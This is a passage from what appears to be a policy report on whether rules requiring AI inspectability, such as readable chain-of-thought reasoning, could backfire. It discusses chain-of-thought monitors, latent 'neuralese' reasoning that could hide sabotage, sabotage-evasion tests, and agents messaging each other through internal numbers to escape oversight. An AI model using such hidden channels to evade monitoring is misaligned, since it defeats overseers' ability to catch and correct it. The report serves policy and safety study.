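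Even the safety gain depends on how the harm arises. If the harm depends on how many people use opaque systems, and nearly all of A's customers switch to B, each firm still suffers about 8 in harm. A then gets −13 if it obeys and −10 if it builds an opaque system and pays the fine, so it breaks the rule. The fine would have to exceed 5 to keep A's system readable, and even then almost everyone would be using an opaque system.

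### Matching the remedy to the cost

Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. They say the choice among these depends on how the cost of keeping models monitorable, or the "monitorability tax", compares with the benefit to society. This cost can be extra computing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run.

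In the game, this tax is the 5 that a lone opaque developer takes from its rival. If it were only 3, going opaque alone would bring 3 − 4 = −1, and neither firm would do it. At 5, a developer gains only 1 by going opaque, so a public promise might be enough if breaking it would lose the firm some customers or staff. At 15, the gain is 11. Companies would struggle to impose a penalty that large on each other, but a government could. However, a foreign rival outside the law could still go opaque and leave the home developer with −19, which makes a domestic rule hard to sustain and strengthens the case for an international one.

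The reputational penalty has been tested once, in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while disclosing that it was harder to monitor than earlier models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that the disclosure drew significant scrutiny but didn't stop the release, and they conclude that reputation alone may not be enough. They also describe a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind to preserve transparent architectures through developer commitments or possibly regulation. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor, much as Rudin's rule requires whoever wants to use an opaque design to justify it.

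*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, gives reasons to doubt all of these remedies. Voluntary restraint is hard to sustain when it may drive a firm out of business. National rules are less effective when developers can choose a more lenient country, and treaties are hard to enforce.

Pessimism about voluntary agreements comes partly from treating the game as a single choice. Developers release new models many times, and each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose A and B each promise to build readable systems as long as the other does, and to switch permanently to opaque ones after a breach. A firm that breaks the promise gains 1 once and then loses 8 in every later round. If it gives each round a fraction δ of the weight it gives the round before, keeping the promise is the better choice when 8δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 1, or δ is above one-ninth,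 so even a fairly impatient firm would keep it. This assumes that the other firm notices a breach by the next round, and that the first to switch doesn't gain a lead its rival can never close. The second assumption is risky in a field where better models speed up the work on their successors.

Another objection is that readable reasoning may not be worth coordinating to preserve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought can mislead and are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". If so, losing them does less harm than the game assumes. With a loss of 2 per opaque system instead of 4, two opaque firms would lose only 4 each, and keeping them readable would take a fine above 3. The reply is that a monitor can be useful without a complete explanation. OpenAI found that monitors that read the chain of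 thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, in almost every setting it studied. GPT-6 Astra shows that this advantage may not last, and coordination is meant to preserve it.

### How anyone could check compliance

Delaney and colleagues want governments to set up ways to verify compliance before any policy needs them, and developers to publish monitorability test results with each model. They also want outside researchers to work on monitoring the next generation of architectures, in case the effort to preserve the current ones fails.

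An inspector of architectures would need to know how much hidden reasoning a design allows, which developers regard as a trade secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that an outside evaluator publish only a rough range for the opaque serial depth of a company's most capable models, meaning how many hidden steps they can take in sequence. The evaluator could express each figure as a multiple of a public model's depth, so readers might learn that a secret model can take four times as many hidden steps without learning how it does so. Interviews with employees, and a channel for them to report false statements, might be enough for the evaluator to do this without seeing the design.

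The reports would cover internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This matters for an agreement between rivals because a developer could otherwise keep its public models readable while preparing an opaque replacement. Evaluators could also compare how fast a company's models improve overall with how fast they improve when they can't write out their reasoning. If performance without written reasoning improves unusually quickly, the new design may be enabling more hidden reasoning.

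Developers do not yet offer this much. Davies and Bearman found that, by mid-October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each made only partial disclosures about access to reasoning and about architecture. They scored the chance that developers would agree to share architecture details at 2 out of 5, because the information is commercially sensitive. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the University of Oxford, outlines workable ways to verify some AI agreements between countries but expects technical and political barriers to others, particularly detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons.

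The timing of a check matters too. In an online debate, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant argues for a commitment not to train models with latent reasoning, because once a model exists, its makers have put months of effort into it and have every reason to read ambiguous test results in its favour. Starting again with a different architecture would also be extremely expensive. Another replies that banning a design on suspicion is harder than stopping a model once there is clear evidence that it is less monitorable. That evidence could arrive late, though, if a new architecture makes little difference at first but makes hidden reasoning improve faster with each generation.

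### Whether a rule makes compliance cheaper

Defenders of mandates expect the cost of inspectability, which this report has so far treated as fixed, to fall once developers have to pay it. The idea goes back to the economist John Hicks, who argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when something becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation.

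The earlier example of a firm's choice, in which real compliance cost 15 and leaving the rule's scope cost 12, shows when a mandate would have this effect. Suppose research could cut the cost of real compliance to 10. Without a mandate, the firm wouldn't comply at all, so the research would save it nothing. With a mandate, the research would save it 2, because it could comply for 10 instead of paying 12 to leave. If lawmakers raised the cost of leaving to 16, the research would save it 5, because the firm would otherwise comply at 15. But if weak enforcement let the firm fake compliance for 3, the research would again save it nothing, so firms have little reason to make compliance cheaper when a rule is easy to evade.

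American rules on coal power are a well-documented case in which costs fell. From the late 1970s, new coal plants had to remove most of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust even if they burned low-sulphur coal, which in practice meant installing scrubbers. These usually spray the exhaust with a mixture of limestone and water. Early scrubbers clogged and corroded, and many power companies opposed them. In a 2003 study of scrubber patents, the economist David Popp found that inventions from the years of this rule made scrubbers cheaper to run. Edward Rubin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2004 that the cost of building a scrubber fell by about 11% each time total installed capacity doubled.

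The rule applied only to new plants, so it also gave power companies a reason to keep older, dirtier ones running, as Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). A law that makes compliance cheaper can also encourage companies to evade it.

By contrast, quotas for cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from grass, wood and crop waste, didn't produce a workable commercial process in time. Congress set rising quotas in 2007, including 500 million gallons for 2012, when nobody had a process that worked at commercial scale. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the 2012 figure to about 10 million gallons, and producers made only about 20,000. Oil refiners had to use the fuel or buy government credits instead, although they weren't the companies trying to develop it. In 2013 a federal court struck down the 2012 quota, finding that the agency had let its hopes for the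 industry influence its forecast.

Scrubbers already worked, though badly, when the rule took effect, and their makers could count on customers. Readable reasoning is in a similar position, because current models already produce it and the developers who would have to comply also do the research. A requirement that developers fully explain a large neural network looks more like the ethanol quota, because nobody knows how to do that and a deadline wouldn't change it.

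The main objection is that a rule encourages invention only in what it rewards. Popp found that the early patents made scrubbers cheaper but no better at removing sulphur. Removal improved after a 1990 law let companies profit from each extra ton they removed. Similarly, requiring readable reasoning could lead developers to find cheaper ways to produce readable text, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing.

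Defenders can reply that a law could also require evidence that the text is accurate. Davies and Bearman describe a test in which an evaluator rewords a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's performance drops. A drop suggests that the original wording carried information that a reader would miss. They found no standard version of the test, and they avoid prescribing particular tests partly because developers could optimise for them.

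## The view that it depends on what the rule binds

Some writers think that whether an inspectability mandate helps or backfires depends on how lawmakers write it, including what it penalises, when it applies and which company has to obey it. Economists have worked out part of this for audits, where the same inspections can lead one firm to make its algorithm clearer and another to make it less clear.

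### When audits encourage explanation and when they encourage concealment

*From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025) studies a firm whose algorithm may break the law without the firm knowing. The firm can pay to make the algorithm more explainable. It can also look for faults and fix them, which is cheaper when the algorithm is more explainable. A regulator audits some firms and fines those whose misconduct it can prove, but its audits miss some cases.

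In their earlier working paper, *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (2022), they write the firm's expected cost as

*C*(*x*) + Ψ(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *m* × η(*x*) × *F*.

Here *x* is how explainable the algorithm is, and *C* is the cost of moving *x* away from its natural level in either direction. The chance that the algorithm obeys the law is *p*, and Ψ is what the firm spends to reach that chance. The last term is the expected fine, which is the chance of misconduct times the chance *m* of an audit, the chance η that an audit finds the misconduct, and the fine *F*. Explainability lowers Ψ, which helps the firm, but it may also raise η, which helps the regulator.

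Suppose a lender's pricing algorithm has a 50% chance of illegally overcharging some customers. The regulator audits half of all lenders, an audit detects misconduct 60% of the time when it exists, and the fine is 100, so the lender's expected fine is 15. The lender can spend 4 to make the algorithm explainable and then another 6 to find and fix most of the faults, which cuts the chance of misconduct to 10% and the expected fine to 3. Its total expected cost is then 13 instead of 15, so it makes both investments, whereas with no audits it would have spent nothing.

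In this version of the example, the audit depends on explainability. Auditors catch misconduct 90% of the time if the algorithm is explainable, 60% if the lender leaves it unchanged, and 10% if the lender pays 4 to obscure it.

| Lender's choice | Chance of misconduct | Cost if audits work equally well on any algorithm | Cost if audits depend on explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the algorithm alone | 50% | 15 | 15 |
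| Explain it and fix faults | 10% | 13 | 14.5 |
| Obscure it | 50% | 19 | 6.5 |

In the last column, the lender obscures its algorithm. An audit would lead to a fine 9% of the time with an explainable algorithm (a 10% chance of misconduct, which auditors catch 90% of the time), but only 5% of the time with an obscured one. A bigger fine wouldn't change the lender's choice unless the lender could get misconduct much closer to zero.

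Whether firms obscure their algorithms depends heavily on how well the regulator can audit opaque systems. For one set of cost functions, Lambin and Raizonville find that firms start to obscure their algorithms when *b* exceeds η³*KF*/4, where *b* is how much each unit of explainability adds to the detection rate, η is the share of misconduct that audits catch in an untouched algorithm, *K* is the harm from misconduct, and *F* is the fine. With a harm of 1 and a fine of 4, the threshold is η³. It is 0.125 if audits catch half of all misconduct and 0.512 if they catch 80%. Firms therefore have less reason to build a black box when the regulator can already find faults in one. But if audits find nothing in an untouched algorithm, firms neither explain nor comply.

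When explainability helps auditors a lot, Lambin and Raizonville suggest that lawmakers consider either no audits or a minimum standard of explainability. The case for no audits is weaker than it sounds, because in their basic model a firm that faces no audits makes no effort to comply, so audits can't make misconduct more likely. At worst, audits make algorithms more opaque and lead firms to waste money obscuring them. Under this report's definition, that is mostly a failure rather than a backfire.

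The rule backfires if a firm makes its system opaque and can then no longer find faults it would have looked for anyway. Frontier developers fit that description better than lenders do. They monitor their models partly to protect their own computers and code, and a developer that made its model's reasoning unreadable to keep auditors out could no longer monitor that reasoning either.

A minimum standard avoids this problem, but it requires someone to define and measure explainability. Lambin and Raizonville mention testing what causes an algorithm's decisions or doing a demanding technical analysis of its code.

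### Auditing the firms that are easiest to audit

When explainability has no effect on the audits themselves, it helps to require firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are before the regulator decides whom to audit. A regulator who sees that a firm has invested in explainability can infer that the firm is probably complying, and audit it less. Firms then invest more in explainability to avoid audits.

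When explainability makes audits more effective, disclosure can have the opposite effect. A hundred audits of explainable lenders like the one above would find 9 cases of misconduct, compared with 5 for lenders with obscured algorithms. A regulator who wants to prove as many cases as possible will audit the explainable lenders, although the others break the law five times as often. If it audited every explainable lender instead of half of them, explaining would cost a lender 19, more than leaving the algorithm alone. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". It is most likely when fines are small and explainability does little to make compliance cheaper. They propose that the regulator commit in advance not to exploit explainability, which the legislature might ensure by changing the agency's goals.

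They also point out that their regulator has to prove misconduct, and that making firms prove their innocence would strongly increase the incentive to explain. In the lender example, if we treat the detection rates as the chance that an auditor can make sense of the algorithm, the lender now pays the fine whenever an auditor can't clear it. Obscuring the algorithm, which protected the lender when the regulator had to prove its case, then costs 51.5, compared with 35 for leaving it alone and 19.5 for explaining it and fixing the faults.

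Some frontier AI laws slightly favor opaque models. In Illinois, a developer must report certain incidents in which a model deceives it to get around monitoring. A developer that can read its model's reasoning will probably find, and have to report, more of these incidents than one that can't. Because first penalties are capped at $1 million, this is unlikely to determine any developer's choice of architecture, but heavier penalties for reported incidents would make the problem worse.

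### Limits on inputs, designs and outcomes

In their chapter on regulating algorithms, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess compare limits on an algorithm's inputs, limits on its design, and tests of its outputs. The differences are clearest in credit scoring.

An input rule might forbid a lender to use an applicant's race. An examiner can check this quickly by reading the list of variables, but a flexible model can often infer most of the missing information from the variables that remain, such as neighbourhood and type of previous loans. Talia Gillis simulated mortgage pricing in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) and concluded that removing protected characteristics does not rule out discrimination, and that the law should focus on outcomes instead.

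A design rule could limit the lender to a linear model with five variables. That would make the model easy to examine, but with the loss of accuracy that Blattner and colleagues measured. An outcome rule would let the lender choose the design but require it to test the finished model on a sample of applicants to see whether approval rates differ too much between groups. The test catches discrimination however it arises, including in ways nobody anticipated, but somebody has to decide in advance which groups to compare, which applicants to include, and how large a gap to allow.

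For a frontier developer, the rules also apply at different times. Suppose a developer chooses an architecture in January, finishes training in June, gives the model to its own staff in July and releases it in September. An architecture rule could stop an opaque design in January, when the developer would lose only some prototypes. An outcome rule could not be applied until June, when there is a trained model to test but the developer has already spent most of the money. A disclosure rule could apply at any stage, but it could stop a system only indirectly, if somebody reads the report and has the power or influence to object.

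Architecture rules have their own weakness because they restrict something only loosely connected to the danger. A ban on latent reasoning could block a design that later turned out to be easy to monitor, while allowing an ordinary transformer whose written reasoning had become unreadable through training. Lawmakers could block fewer monitorable designs by restricting only architectures with no fixed limit on opaque serial depth, which can be defined precisely, but that rule would still allow the unreadable transformer.

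A demanding disclosure rule might resemble what Redwood Research has asked companies to do voluntarily. Each company would explain in a published policy which architectures it thinks could hide much more reasoning, what evidence would persuade it that one of them is safe to use, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly what share of its research staff and computing goes into such designs. About every six months, outside experts would see the unredacted results of the company's monitorability tests, run some of their own, and publish their findings.

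The policy document matters most because it commits a developer to a standard of evidence before the developer has results to defend, so outsiders could see if the developer later lowered the standard. Redwood also wants reports to cover whether AI agents send each other messages as internal numbers rather than text. Otherwise, a plan that several models worked out between them could escape a rule about written reasoning.

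### The dispute over testing finished models

In August 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, started the online debate about a ban on neuralese quoted in the previous section. His post, in *evhub's Shortform*, proposes an outcome rule. He begins with the risk reports that AI companies publish. He thinks their most important argument is that current models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, and that this argument depends heavily on monitors reading the chain of thought. He therefore sees hidden reasoning as dangerous almost entirely because it could help a model hide sabotage.

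Under Hubinger's rule, a lab would give a model to its own staff only if the model still failed to carry out difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers had made a serious effort to bring out its abilities. The rule tests what the model could do if it tried, so good behaviour in ordinary use would not count in its favour. The monitor could use any interpretability method that the lab uses in practice, whether it reads the model's written reasoning or its internal numbers. Hubinger would start with a joint statement by the labs, a call for legislation, or a transparency requirement, rather than a full ban.

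Much of the appeal of such a rule is that people on both sides of the dispute over latent reasoning could accept it. Anyone who believes better tools will make internal numbers readable can build those tools and pass the test. A lab that fails can improve its monitoring or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor. The rule also applies to internal use, so a lab can't avoid it by keeping the model in-house.

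The rule also puts the burden of proof on the lab, as Lambin and Raizonville's analysis suggests it should. An opaque model is harder for the monitor to catch, which makes the lab more likely to fail under this rule but would make it less likely to be punished under a system of fines for proven misconduct.

One participant objected that labs would bend the test, since a finished model takes months of work and its makers want to use it. Hubinger himself says the trickiest part of his proposal is deciding how much effort testers should put in. If they do too little, a dangerous model passes, but if they train the model directly against the monitor for long enough, perhaps no model would pass. A lab could defend many choices between those extremes. If there were five reasonable ways to run the test, each with an independent 20% chance of passing a model that should fail, a lab that tried all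 five would have a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. The participant expects a lab whose model does fail to settle for a half-measure, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability, because starting again would cost so much.

The same participant pointed out that such tests cover only a few known kinds of misbehaviour. Someone who reads a model's reasoning during ordinary work may notice something nobody thought to test for, such as the model misunderstanding who it works for. A lab could switch to latent reasoning, show that its new tools catch sabotage as reliably as before, and still lose this broader source of information. Some people also think latent reasoning makes a model more likely to develop hidden aims, and testing whether monitors can catch sabotage would not address that.

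The critic suggested having both rules. An architecture commitment would keep most of the hard cases from reaching the test, which would reduce the pressure to relax it, and would give interpretability researchers more time. The test would cover what the commitment misses, such as an ordinary transformer that has learned to reason without writing anything down. The drawback is that a lab couldn't use a latent design that really was easy to monitor, however well the design did on the test. Lawmakers could allow exceptions after outside review, but every lab with a finished model would apply for one.

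The critic also suggested a disclosure version, in which labs would publish the monitorability of the models they use internally and a third party would vouch for the method and the results. Since no single score would decide whether a lab could use its model, the lab would have less reason to fight over the method. Evaluators could also use newer, less settled tests that would be too easy to dispute if labs had to pass them. One example is planting a fault in a model and seeing whether investigators find it.

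Hubinger's answer in the previous section was that clear evidence would make a bad design easier to stop. That helps only if the evidence arrives before the developer has built everything else around the design.

Other participants disagreed about whether an architecture rule is workable. One thought "neuralese" was too vague for a binding rule, and liked Hubinger's proposal because it would also cover the hidden reasoning that grows as ordinary models get larger. That makes it partly a cap on capabilities. Another thought that designs with no limit on hidden sequential steps had perhaps a 25% chance of becoming a problem, but that the problem could quickly become very dangerous. This participant thought a ban was feasible because such designs have a precise mathematical definition. A third doubted the premise, since monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently missed serious failures.

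Those failures matter for the outcome rule because it relies on a monitor that works as well in daily use as in the test. They don't show that an architecture rule would have done better, because a lab can fail to catch a model with perfectly readable reasoning if nobody reads it.

### Which company should have to comply

Most businesses that use AI don't train their own models. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes will probably adapt a general-purpose model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Lawmakers have to decide which of the two companies a rule should bind, and their choice changes how the other one behaves.

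Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game between a regulator, a developer and a deployer (the company that adapts the developer's model). The regulator announces minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue, the developer builds a model with some level of safety, and the deployer can add more. In the simplest version, customers pay more for safer products, and each company's safety costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

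If the companies split revenue equally and all the cost and revenue parameters are 1, their formulas give these results:

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.40; only the deployer is liable | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Final product must reach 0.60; only the deployer is liable | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
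| Developer must reach 0.50 and the deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.40 makes the product 20% less safe than the 0.50 it would have reached with no rule. The developer knows that the deployer has to reach 0.40 whatever happens, so it does no safety work and lets the deployer pay for all of it. The deployer still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

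Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, unless one company takes all the revenue, there is always some weak floor on the deployer that lowers safety. A weak floor is one below the level the companies would have reached by themselves. A stronger floor, such as 0.60, raises safety, though the developer keeps nearly all the benefit. In an example with one developer and three deployers, a floor on the deployers alone made two of the three products less safe, and adding a floor for the developer prevented this.

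Both companies make more money in the last row than they would with no rule. Each company's safety work raises the other's revenue, but neither takes that into account when it decides how much to do. They could both promise to do more, but the deployer moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. A rule that binds both makes the promises credible, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

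The result depends on the developer already doing voluntary safety work that it can withdraw. Developers do such work when customers will pay for it. They have less reason to protect people who never buy the product, so a weak rule about harm to outsiders would displace less voluntary effort.

The deployer in this model can always make up for safety that the developer leaves out, but a real deployer can't always do the same for inspectability. A medical software company can check summaries against the original notes, but it can't make a model's reasoning readable if the developer has built the model to reason in its internal numbers. A deployer with a strict duty to explain would have to buy from a developer that kept its model readable, so the duty would put pressure on developers instead of relieving it. The duty would backfire again if the law accepted a post-hoc explanation, because the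 deployer can add one to any model and the developer would lose nothing by making its model opaque.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, advise lawmakers to identify the harm as precisely as possible and then find the actor best placed to prevent it. They warn that rules become less targeted further up the supply chain. A rule for a general-purpose model affects both a hospital and someone who wants help with a poem. Laufer thinks looking for the single best-placed company is the wrong approach, since a rule for one company changes what the others do.

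On inspectability, the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because developers and deployers are best placed to do different things. Only the developer can keep a model's reasoning readable or give examiners access to its internal workings. The deployer knows which facts about a patient or borrower went into a decision, and is the company that person will ask. Europe's AI Act is set to divide the work less evenly. From December 2027, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market will have to make the system's output interpretable, even if it built the system on someone else's model. The developer of the underlying model has to document it but doesn't have to keep its reasoning readable.

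## What inspectability costs in capability

Requiring inspectability would backfire only if complying puts a company at a disadvantage. Researchers have measured how inspectability affects capability many times for tabular data (tables with a row for each person or case and a column for each fact). They have measured it much less often for language models, and mostly on models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

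### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO gave contestants about 10,000 real applications for home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against the value of their homes. Each application came with 23 facts from a credit file, and the task was to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, so guessing would have been right about half the time. FICO asked for explanations of the model and of its individual predictions but didn't require a model that people could read from start to finish.

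Rudin's group built an interpretable model anyway, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). It sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as missed payments and length of credit history, and converts each group's total points into a risk of default. For instance, an outside risk rating of 63 or less adds 1.799 points, while a rating above 80 subtracts 1.094. The model then weights the ten risks and combines them into one, so anyone with the points, the weights and a calculator can reproduce the result.

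The group later compared this model with a range of others in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). They trained each model on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, ten times in all, holding back a different tenth each time. XGBoost, in the table below, is a popular program for building boosted trees.

| Model | Readable throughout? | Accuracy | AUC |
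|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin's group's entry | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| A simpler version with one layer of points | Yes | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | No | 69.7% | 0.757 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks people. An AUC of 0.806 means that, given one applicant who defaulted and one who repaid, the model rates the defaulter as riskier about 81% of the time. The interpretable entry scored slightly higher than XGBoost on both measures, but each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test groups, so it is sensible to treat the result as a tie.

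Chen and colleagues sorted each fact into bands, such as a rating from 64 to 70, and used those bands for every model in the table, which helped the opaque models somewhat. On the raw numbers, XGBoost's accuracy fell to 70.9%. XGBoost can find its own cutoffs, so the drop suggests that it was fitting noise, and a specialist might have made it slightly more accurate with different settings.

### What a small difference is worth to a lender

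A gap of 0.6 points in accuracy means six more correct predictions per 1,000 applicants. Their value depends on which mistakes the better model avoids. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs it $5,000. Rejecting six applicants who would have repaid costs $3,000, while approving six who default costs $30,000. For a lender with a million applicants a year, the gap would cost between $3 million and $30 million, so a large lender would care about it even if few applicants noticed.

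That makes small gaps matter when they are real and favour the opaque model. In the FICO data, the gap is too small to be sure of and favours the inspectable model, so accuracy gives a lender no reason to choose the black box. In the earlier example of a firm's choice, faking compliance under weak enforcement cost 3 units, so a lender that could comply properly for less would do so even with few inspectors.

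The loss of secrecy may matter more to a company that sells scores. In their contest entry, Chen and colleagues wondered whether FICO would rather keep a "secret sauce" than release a model anyone could read, and they suspected that they had served FICO's customers better than FICO had. Rudin makes a similar complaint about the business model behind COMPAS.

FICO reported that the biggest benefit of machine learning in its own credit-scoring experiments was producing highly predictive models efficiently, and the drawback was that the models were opaque. It recommends using machine learning to help experts build readable scorecards faster. FICO sells scorecards, so it isn't neutral, but its account fits the contest results.

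### Where opaque models still win on tables

Credit data may be unusually easy to model in a readable way. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven common machine-learning methods with seven additive models on 20 tabular datasets. Additive models give each input variable its own curve and add up the results. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. Opaque models could still often be more accurate under this finding, though not always.

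Opaque models tend to be more accurate than simple inspectable ones when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, hourly demand for rental bikes peaks at commuting times on working days, but has one broad peak around midday on days off. A plain additive model has only one curve for the hour, so it averages the two patterns and gets both wrong. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a model that fits a separate hourly curve for each kind of day and chooses between them by a rule people can read.

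In the paper's tests on 24 datasets, XGBoost beat the plain additive model on 12 of the 14 where the task was to predict a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 with a yes-or-no answer. The new model matched or beat XGBoost on 6 of the yes-or-no datasets but on only 3 of the quantity datasets. Nobody tuned the models to individual datasets, so a firm that did might get different results.

This difference probably matters for lending. A lender that only approves or refuses loans can tolerate some error in its risk estimates. If it refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, an estimate of 10% when the true risk is 15% doesn't change the decision. But a lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge that customer too little. An interpretability rule could therefore harm loan pricing more than loan approval, even with the same customers and data.

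A firm can recover some of the lost accuracy by using a more complicated model that is still readable. On the datasets where the task was to predict a quantity and there was room for improvement, letting each curve depend on one condition typically closed 17% of the gap to XGBoost. Two conditions closed 37% and three closed 49%, but the number of interactions a reader had to follow roughly doubled each time.

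Readers may not follow all the curves. The researchers asked 25 people, about half of whom described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, how the predicted demand for bikes would change with the hour. Participants got 54% of the answers right using the curves and 34% using the heat maps from another supposedly interpretable method. A law that accepted any model of a recognised "interpretable" type might allow some that people misread most of the time.

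Developers may also have to spend longer finding a suitable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, they found no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best. A lender would have to try several methods, and a regulator would be unwise to prescribe one. Methods designed to keep models very small also took significantly longer to train. On tables of ordinary size, though, the extra time can be trivial. The model with switching curves took a median of 21 seconds to train on a laptop, compared with 4 seconds for a plain additive model.

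### Language models that people can read throughout

OpenAI has tried to build language models whose inner workings people can read, but this greatly reduced the models' capability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another, to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, the network is much less able to spread one concept across many units.

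Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail, then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

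Nine connections were enough for the model to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. One unit responds to any quotation mark, another registers which type it is, and a later layer copies the type to the place where the text has to end. In another task, the model had to close a list inside a list with the right number of brackets. The researchers found that the circuit averaged a signal over all the text so far instead of counting brackets. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A developer who could analyse dangerous behaviour this way could predict where a model would fail.

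But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and save little by skipping scattered zeros. Better software could help, but the OpenAI team thinks these models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

If a developer used 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the three state laws, to train a weight-sparse model, it would be about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³. This estimate extrapolates very far from a ratio measured on tiny models, and the true penalty at that size could be larger or smaller. The team hopes to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, but as objects of study rather than as products.

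Reading the model takes work too. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, a far larger share than in an ordinary model. That might make the reading easier to automate, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the models.

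Developers can give up less capability by making only part of a model inspectable. In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Before it picks each word, it passes its internal signal through a layer of concepts, many of them named, so a user can see which concepts led to the choice and reduce the influence of some of them. The company reports scores in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much text. If that holds for larger models, this kind of inspectability takes away little capability. But it reveals much less than full inspectability would, because an ordinary neural network that nobody can read still decides which concepts to activate.

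The OpenAI team has another way to avoid losing capability, which is to leave the capable model unchanged and train a sparse model beside it. Connections between the two translate the internal numbers of one into those of the other. In an early test, the researchers changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest training a sparse model of this kind only on a narrow and important set of cases, such as deception. A developer would lose no capability, but the result is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to an interpretable model. As with other post-hoc explanations, the sparse model may not match the original in the cases that matter.

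### What looped transformers gain

A rule about hidden reasoning would leave the network's weights as hard to interpret as they are now. It would be more likely to restrict designs such as looping, so the performance of looped models gives some idea of how much capability developers would give up.

Looped models look best when compared with ordinary models that have the same number of parameters. ByteDance's researchers reported in 2025 that their Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion. But Ouro passes through its layers four times, which takes about four times as much computing as a single pass. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a 2.6-billion-parameter model with four passes should therefore be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion. By that standard, Ouro's advantage was mostly that it used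 less memory.

| Looped model | Parameters | Passes | Ordinary model to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 | 112 billion |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 4 | 10.4 billion |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 2 | 30 billion, 3 billion active |

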